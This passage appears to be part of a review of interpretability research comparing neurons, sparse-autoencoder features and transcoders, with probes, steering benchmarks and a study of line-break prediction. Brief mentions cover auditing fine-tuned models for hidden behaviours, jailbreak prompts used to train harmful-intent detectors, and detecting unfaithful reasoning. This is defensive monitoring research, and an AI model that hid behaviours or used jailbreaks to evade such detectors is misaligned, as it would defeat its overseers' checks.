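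### How many neurons have one job

Cammarata gives preliminary figures for Qwen3-32B, an open language model. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". He estimates that roughly 90 percent of poles have one main function, about 7 percent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood.

The figures depend on what counts as one job. One neuron detects "iy", but also "diy" and "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata attributes this to "recursive generalisation", in which a neuron gradually comes to respond to related cases during training. He would therefore call the neuron coherent, while someone who saw only the first and last examples might call it polysemantic. The figures also depend on the threshold for counting weak activations. A neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines,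 so its job is broader if those responses count.

In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 percent of neurons in GPT-2 XL interpretable. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, objects that this figure and the later 90 percent aren't directly comparable. Hindustan Times reports a closer comparison, in which Cammarata uses modern tools on the same model and estimates that about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. Newer models therefore can't explain most of the increase, but it could come from better tools, a looser standard, or both.

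Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic, according to IBTimes UK. He also doubts that labelled neurons can guarantee a complete understanding of a model. In an example from Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects might contribute to something dangerous only when it fires together with a neuron for socks. This interaction wouldn't be visible from the two neurons' labels, which is a reason to trace circuits even if every neuron has a clear meaning.

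### Testing descriptions of neurons

The essay's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), relies less on judgements about what counts as one concept. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such models are sparse by design because they divide their MLPs into many groups of neurons and use only some groups for each token.

In a first test of how many activations the model needs, removing the weakest 92.2 percent raised the prediction loss by only 2.9 percent. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. The removal still left 78 of every 1,000 activations, so researchers need attribution to find the few that matter for a particular answer.

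Next, Tigges and colleagues studied which earlier neurons activate each neuron and which later parts of the model use its output. They grouped these small circuits into "modes", each with its own computational role. Most neurons had only one mode or one far more important than the rest. For example, a neuron for Colorado has a rare second mode for tornadoes. They acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

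Finally, AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions, which the researchers tested in three ways:

- A judge model used the description to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95 percent of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A model simulated the neuron's strong activations token by token. Using these simulated values repaired 73 percent of the damage from removing the neuron, relative to the most that such a repair could achieve.
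- A model wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The second test is the most relevant to circuits, because it measures whether a description captures what the rest of the model uses. The first is fairly easy to pass, since a description such as "Colorado" will distinguish a passage about Denver from random text even if the neuron responds to mountain states in general. Passages about Utah would be a harder test.

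*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a response to both Goodfire publications, notes that nobody outside the major laboratories knows whether the techniques work on models with unpublished architectures. It adds that interpretability is supposed to help anticipate problematic behaviour in unfamiliar situations. A description or feature label that works on ordinary text may not cover those situations.

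### What a neuron adds to the residual stream

A neuron that responds to unrelated inputs may still affect the output in the same way each time. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, therefore looked at what neurons contribute to the output. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B is active both when the model names the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it names the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron promotes "John", but an automatic description of its inputs doesn't mention the name.

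Shone and Dunlap interpreted the neurons' output vectors with a technique called the J-lens. It builds on *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), which introduced a way to identify concepts that a model is ready to put into words. In about 1 percent or fewer of the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once.

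A neuron could add one concept in one context and a different concept in another, for instance by changing sign, without counting as a failure, so this figure doesn't mean that 99 percent of neurons have a single meaning. The lens is also designed for concepts that a model can express in words, so it may be less suited to other information that neurons carry. A single effect per prompt may still be enough for circuit tracing, because the graph covers only that prompt.

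Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most layers. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. A fact can therefore be spread over many neurons and still be interpretable.

A companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), tested practical uses of neurons. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods, and neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. These results show that neurons can be useful without a trained dictionary, but not that they are the best units for explaining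 a computation.

### Evidence for learned features

Ameisen and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion about neurons in 2025. They set neuron activations below various thresholds to zero and compared the remaining neurons with transcoder features. Raising the threshold made the neurons easier to interpret but removed more of the MLP's output. Transcoders clearly beat the thresholded neurons on both interpretability and graph quality.

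Vision models also provide evidence for features. In the vision transformers discussed earlier, feature circuits were much more faithful than circuits made of what the researchers called neurons. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that SAEs on early layers found curve detectors that researchers had not seen when they examined single neurons, filling gaps in the known set. The SAEs also split some polysemantic neurons into features with clearer meanings. Cammarata's explanation of the messy late layers doesn't account for these early-layer results.

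*I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) suggests that the residual stream compresses many concepts into few dimensions but MLP neurons don't, because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If so, researchers could use neurons to describe what MLPs do but might still need features to describe the residual stream, for example to explain what an attention head responds to.

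### Why the comparisons disagree

The choice of unit probably explains much of the neurons' poor results in vision transformers. The "neurons" there appear to be residual stream coordinates, which also did badly in Llama. Using MLP activations instead might close much of the gap.

The choice of unit can't explain what Ameisen and colleagues found, because they used real MLP neurons. The attribution method is also an unlikely explanation, since a threshold removes neurons before attribution begins. The threshold is a more likely one, because a weakly active neuron can matter a great deal if its output vector points towards the answer, and thousands of small contributions can add up. Arora and colleagues instead kept neurons with large effects and set the rest to their averages, which preserves the usual background activity. They point out that Ameisen and colleagues don't report the most direct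 comparison, which would replace CLT features with neurons and keep the rest of the method the same.

The two groups also measured different things. A circuit for verb agreement only has to preserve the difference between two logits, and much of the model's other activity is the same for "has" and "have". Ameisen and colleagues tested whether units were easy to interpret and whether graphs accounted for the computation on varied text. Neurons could therefore be as good as SAE features for controlling a narrow behaviour but worse than transcoder features for explaining a prediction.

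To settle the question, researchers would have to compare both kinds of unit in the same model. Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B are good candidates because both have public per-layer and cross-layer transcoders. Researchers could draw graphs for the same prompts with the same attribution formula, keep all neurons as candidates, and prune each graph to the same number of nodes. They could then test the units' descriptions on near misses instead of random text, and use each graph to predict the effects of interventions in the original model. They should fix the strength of each intervention in advance and use random groups of units as controls.

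Features that don't resemble any single neuron would be the most informative cases. If suppressing such a feature changes the output as its graph predicts, and no small group of neurons reproduces the effect, the neuron circuit is missing a concept the model uses. If a few neurons have the same effect and their descriptions predict it equally well, the transcoder adds little. Shabalin and Piotrowski's finding that features unlike any neuron barely match the MLP's response to small changes makes the second result plausible, but they didn't test larger interventions.

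## What circuits add to a static map of the latent space

Circuits take a lot of work to build, whether from features or from neurons. Researchers can map what one layer represents with much less work, without tracing how the model uses it. Such a static map can show, for example, that a vision transformer represents water. Circuit tracing is worth the extra work only if it reveals something the map leaves out.

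### What the static methods produce

A linear probe is a classifier with one weight for each number in the activation vector $x$. It estimates the probability that a concept is present as

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ on labelled examples. The result is one direction, $w$, for one concept that the researcher chose in advance. An even simpler method, difference-in-means, needs no training. It subtracts the average activation vector of examples without the concept from the average of examples with it.

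A concept activation vector, which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, is also a direction that separates examples of a concept, such as striped textures, from other examples. The accompanying test measures whether a small step along this direction would raise the logit for a label, such as "zebra". If the step would raise it for 80 of 100 zebra pictures, the score is 0.8. The score links the concept to the output only through a gradient, and doesn't show whether the concept is active on a particular picture or which steps lead from stripes to "zebra". Marks and colleagues add that methods of this kind need data that isolate the concept, so researchers must already suspect what they are looking for.

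Projections and clustering need no labels. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which activations vary most, and plotting the first two gives a map on which similar inputs tend to lie close together. Clustering divides the inputs into groups. Klindt and colleagues trace the history back to 1989, when Ritter and Kohonen arranged words on such a map using statistics about which words occur together. A person still has to interpret the result. If boats lie next to harbours, the reason could be water, ships or the colour blue.

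Researchers can use an SAE simply as a catalogue of features, each with a label and a list of the inputs that activate it most. Sparse codes are often easier to interpret than ordinary coordinates. Klindt and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment by Faruqui and colleagues, in which people had to find the word that didn't belong in a group. They were right 57 percent of the time when the groups came from the coordinates of ordinary word vectors, and 71 percent when they came from sparse versions of the same vectors. The catalogue can include concepts nobody thought to look for, although another training run would produce a partly different catalogue.

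### Information that a model contains but doesn't use

Researchers knew long before attribution graphs that a successful probe can be misleading, for example because it has learned the task itself. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to detect this. Suppose a probe distinguishes nouns from verbs. For the control task, researchers give every word in the vocabulary a random label and train the same kind of probe to predict it. Because the labels are unrelated to grammar, this second probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label. If the first probe scores 97 percent and the second scores 95 percent (invented numbers), the first probe's success is little evidence of how the model represents grammar.

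Even a probe that passes this test shows only that the information is easy to decode. Amnesic probing, which Yanai Elazar and colleagues published in 2021, tests whether the model uses it. If $w$ is a probe's direction, scaled to length 1, researchers replace each activation vector with

$$x' = x - (w \cdot x)\,w$$

Elazar and colleagues train a linear probe to decode a property from a model's activations, remove the information the probe uses, and repeat with new probes until none does better than guessing. The model then continues from the altered activations. If its predictions get worse, they depended on something that the procedure removed. Elazar and colleagues found that how well a probe could decode a property didn't correlate with how much the model's predictions depended on it.

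Amnesic probing can also go wrong when the directions for two concepts overlap. Suppose the hull and water directions each have length 1 and their dot product is 0.5, and the score for "boat" is the dot product of the activation vector with the hull direction. For a picture of a boat on a trailer, with a hull at strength 1 and no water, the score is 1. Removing the water direction lowers it to 0.75, because part of the hull signal lies along that direction. The drop would suggest that the model used the water concept, although the picture contains no water. Ablating an accurate water feature avoids this mistake, because the feature is inactive on that picture and the score stays at 1.

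Amnesic probing shows that researchers can test whether a concept affects the output by intervening on the model, without tracing a circuit. They can intervene on any direction in the latent space. A circuit might add a list of candidate concepts that doesn't depend on the researchers' guesses, and the steps by which each candidate acts.

### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Marks and colleagues tested whether such a list is useful. Their method, SHIFT, removes features that a person judges irrelevant to a classifier's task. They used a collection of professional biographies labeled by profession and gender, and trained the classifier only on male professors and female nurses. Gender predicts profession perfectly in this training set, so a probe for gender would have the same labels as a probe for profession, and probing these data could not separate the two concepts.

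The experiment had four steps:

1. Marks and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model.
2. They estimated how much setting each SAE feature to zero would change the classifier's performance on the training data. The resulting circuit contained 67 features.
3. They inspected each feature by hand, looking at the passages of general text that activated it most and at the tokens whose probabilities changed most when they ablated it. They judged 55 features irrelevant to profession, including some that promote words associated with women.
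4. They set these 55 features to zero. In one version, they then trained the classifier further on the same biased data.

They tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. A good classifier should predict profession well, but its answers should match gender only about 50 percent of the time. The last column of the table gives the classifier's accuracy on profession for the group where it did worst. All figures are percentages.

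| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 neurons chosen with balanced labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| 55 features chosen with balanced labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

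Concept bottleneck probing trains a classifier using only the similarity between a text's activations and a set of concept vectors. It is the only competitor in the table that, like SHIFT, doesn't use labels from the balanced data. With further training, SHIFT came close to a classifier trained on balanced data. Choosing features by human judgement also worked at least as well as using the balanced labels to pick the features with the largest effect on gender.

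Marks and colleagues gave up on a version of SHIFT that used neurons because they could interpret almost none of the neurons. However, their "neurons" include coordinates that no nonlinear function acts on separately, and Arora and colleagues criticise earlier comparisons for including such coordinates.

SHIFT is good evidence that readable features and causal attribution work well together. It is weaker evidence that tracing connections is useful, because once the researchers had the list of 67 features, they didn't need the edges between them. They also didn't compare this list with one from a static catalogue, such as the features whose activity differs most between the two groups of biographies. The static list would probably also include gender features, along with some that the classifier ignores. The removal of graffiti features from a vision transformer followed a similar procedure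 and has the same limitation.

### Probes against features

SHIFT works without labels for the unwanted concept, but when researchers have labels, simpler methods are hard to beat. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in 2025 on an attempt to detect harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They trained detectors on about 4,000 prompts, some with jailbreaks (additions meant to get around a model's safeguards). They tested the detectors on prompts from other sources, including unfamiliar jailbreaks and harmless requests that look harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous text in capital letters.

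Smith and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a random harmful prompt gets a higher score than a random harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. A linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single SAE feature could not fit the training data. Combinations of about 20 features could, but they did clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAEs further on chats closed only about half the gap.

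Part of the problem is that the SAEs discard relevant information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, its AUROC fell by less than 0.003 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. With the SAE that had received further training, the fall was 0.039.

The features did help reveal unintended differences between the two sets of training prompts. One of the features that best separated the sets responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. Smith and colleagues removed such differences before the comparison. This also helped the linear probes, which might otherwise have relied on punctuation.

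Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a broader test on 113 classification tasks, mostly with Gemma 2 9B. For each task, they trained a classifier, or SAE probe, on the SAE features whose average activity differed most between the two classes. They then tested whether adding these probes to a set of five ordinary methods improved results, choosing the method that did best on validation data for each task and scoring it on separate test data. With plenty of balanced data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 tasks, and average performance was slightly lower than with the ordinary methods alone. SAE probes also brought no meaningful gain when data were scarce, one class was rare or many labels were wrong.

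One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A single feature did this with an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 when Kantamneni and colleagues translated the prompts into French. The feature did not activate at all on the French phrase, so its label, "mentions of living rooms", was accurate for English but too broad.

*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) found that SAE probes do better than ordinary probes on raw activations when they use each feature's maximum over all the tokens in a text. Kantamneni and colleagues saw a similar effect at first. Their SAE probes beat the ordinary probes 2.2 percent of the time when they used only the last token, and 19.6 percent of the time when they used the maximum over tokens. But when the ordinary probes could also combine information from all tokens, the figure fell to 8.7 percent.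 In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers describe the same pattern in several results, which seemed to favour SAEs until they found a stronger baseline.

### Detecting a concept and producing it

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, compared methods on two tasks. The first was to detect a concept in a text. The second was to steer the model, which means changing its activations so that its answers include the concept. They tested 500 concepts at two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and gave the methods that learn from labels 144 examples per concept. A language model rated the steered answers from 0 to 2 for whether they included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a poor result on any of them lowers it sharply. The table shows averages over both models:

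| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

ReFT-r1, the researchers' own method, learns one direction for both tasks, but asking the model to include the concept worked much better for steering. Difference-in-means beat SAE features on both tasks, though only modestly in steering, where it won 58.7 percent of direct comparisons.

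Much of the SAEs' poor detection score comes from the labels. Wu and colleagues took the concepts from automatic labels of SAE features, which often miss a feature's abstract meaning. Choosing features with labelled examples instead raised the score from 0.695 to 0.917. Yet the features that detected a concept better were no better at steering. The linear probe was also nearly the best method in the table at detection but the worst at steering.

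We would expect this if some directions carry information about a concept without having much effect on the output. But it doesn't prove that the model doesn't use these directions. Training a probe finds a direction that separates two groups of examples, and adding a large vector along that direction may push the activations into a state that ordinary text never produces.

### What the comparisons show about circuits

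These three comparisons use features from single layers, not circuits, as detectors or steering vectors, and test whether the features match concepts that people defined. Attribution graphs are instead meant to show which representations affected a particular output. The linear probe's AUROC of 0.999 doesn't show that Gemma refuses harmful requests *because* it represents harmful intent. Smith and colleagues suggest that the model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept, and that the probe may combine many other concepts. If so, a graph of a refusal could correctly contain features for weapons or insults but none for "harmful intent".

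The results still weaken the case for circuits built on such features. If an SAE discards information that the model uses, it ends up in the error nodes. If a feature responds to living rooms only in English, a graph for the same question in French will lack it, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the model handles the two languages separately. Smith and colleagues also don't expect transcoders to transform interpretability any time soon, but they didn't test them.

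Circuits also have not been tested in a comparison as broad as the one with 113 tasks. The SHIFT result comes from one dataset and one small model, and Kantamneni and colleagues count it among several promising results that are each based on a single example. Graph-based detectors of unfaithful reasoning have beaten simpler methods, but only at predicting human labels.

To reconcile the conflicting results, Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* that SAEs may be less effective for acting on known concepts but are especially powerful for discovering unknown ones. This would explain why features do worse than probes at detecting harmful intent but helped to uncover the question marks in the training data.

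Kantamneni and colleagues give a reason for caution even about discovery. In a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT, a feature for punctuation separated the two groups surprisingly well, and so they noticed that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. But they could have learned this from an ordinary classifier, which was also most active on punctuation when they ran it over 2.8 million tokens of general text. In another dataset, a feature for ungrammatical sentences helped reveal examples that people had wrongly labelled as grammatical. An ordinary classifier also found such errors, though the feature was more accurate on them.

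### Curved representations

The methods so far treat a concept as one direction or a few separate ones, which works badly for quantities such as a number, a date or a position in a text. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied such a quantity in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Many documents have lines of limited width, and a model continuing one has to predict where each line ends. This prediction requires information about how many characters the current line already has, how wide the lines are and whether the next word fits.

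In one prompt, the lines were at most 50 characters wide, the current line had 42, and the next word was "aluminum". The attribution graph shows features for the current position and for the width of the previous line. Together, these activate features for the distance to the end of the line. Those features combine with a "say aluminum" feature to activate a feature that predicts a line break.

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's activation vectors for each character count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages lie on a twisting curve. Six dimensions capture 95 percent of the variation among them. A linear probe could still predict the number of characters in the line of text almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of 0.985, even though the model doesn't store the count along one straight line.

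They also found ten features for the character count. Each is active over a range, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65 characters, and usually two or three are active at once. These features follow the curve fairly closely, but they divide one continuous quantity into overlapping pieces. Graphs for short and long lines therefore contain different features, although the model does the same thing in both.

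The curve also explains how the model compares the character count $i$ with the line width $k$, which is hard to see from the separate features. An attention head's score is a dot product, so if the model stored $i$ and $k$ as plain numbers, the score would be proportional to $i \times k$. A line with 40 of 60 characters would then score higher (2,400) than a line with 45 of 50 (2,250), even though the second is much closer to its end.

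On a curve, the comparison works. In a simplified version, the model places each number on a circle, with 2 degrees per character, and a head rotates the count by another 10 degrees. The score is then

$$s = \cos(2k - 2i - 10)$$

with the angle in degrees. It reaches its maximum of 1 whenever exactly five characters are left, whether the line has 45 of 50 characters or 30 of 35. With 20 of 50, it is only about 0.64. Gurnee and colleagues found heads in Claude that rotate the curve for the count so that it lines up with the curve for the width at a small offset. One head alone is imprecise. For example, it gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters. Several heads with different offsets together give a precise estimate.

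Whether the next word fits depends on a second comparison, between its length and the number of characters left on the line. Near the end of the network, these two quantities vary along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't. Using only three dimensions, such a boundary predicted line breaks in real text with an AUROC of 0.91.

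Interventions show that the model uses the curve. Removing the main dimensions of the character count greatly increased the model's prediction loss where a line break came next, but had little effect elsewhere. Replacing the six-dimensional part of the activations with its average for a different count changed whether the model broke the line. Neither a plot of the curve alone nor a probe would have shown that the model uses it.

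Gurnee and colleagues call the burden of dividing a model into many small features a "complexity tax". The geometric description avoids that burden here, but producing one takes researchers a lot of time and requires a quantity with known values, such as a count. Nobody has a comparable scale for concepts such as "harbour" or "refusal". The features may also be hard to recognise as parts of a curve. T-Tech's follow-up with open models, *chasing the counting manifold in open llms*, reports that SAE features recover detailed information about position, but that their automatic labels often miss what they contribute to counting.

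### Which question each method answers

The methods differ in what they can establish and in what researchers have to supply:

| Method | Question | Training | Labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe or concept activation vector | Does this layer contain information about a concept we can name? | very little | collecting labelled examples |
| Amnesic probing | Does the output depend on that information? | several probes | the same, plus choosing controls |
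| Projection or clustering | Which inputs does this layer represent as similar? | little or none | interpreting the map |
| SAE catalogue | Which concepts might this layer represent? | one SAE per layer | labelling features |
| Circuit | Which concepts led to this output, and through which steps? | transcoders for every layer | grouping features and testing the result |
| Study of curves | How does the model represent and compare a quantity? | many probes, or averages for each value | a research project for each quantity |

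Circuits take much more work to produce than a static map. For Gemma 2 2B, a cross-layer transcoder takes more than ten times as long to train as an SAE for one layer. In 2025, four teams shared the work of developing and comparing eleven types of transcoder, which Lin says would have been burdensome for one team. SAEs and transcoders need to be trained only once, but someone also has to interpret each new graph. Prompt length can also be a limit. When Neuronpedia first offered graphs for Qwen3-4B, it accepted prompts of at most 64 tokens.

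A company that wants to check every prompt for harmful intent should therefore use a linear probe, which adds almost nothing to the cost of running the model. A probe is much less useful for explaining one strange answer, because researchers would have to guess the relevant concepts first. In the line-break study, Gurnee and colleagues initially tried probing and interventions without looking at the attribution graph, and made little progress. They later realised they had trained probes for quantities the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of the token's position and the line width. The graph showed them which quantities to look for, and new probes then revealed the curves.
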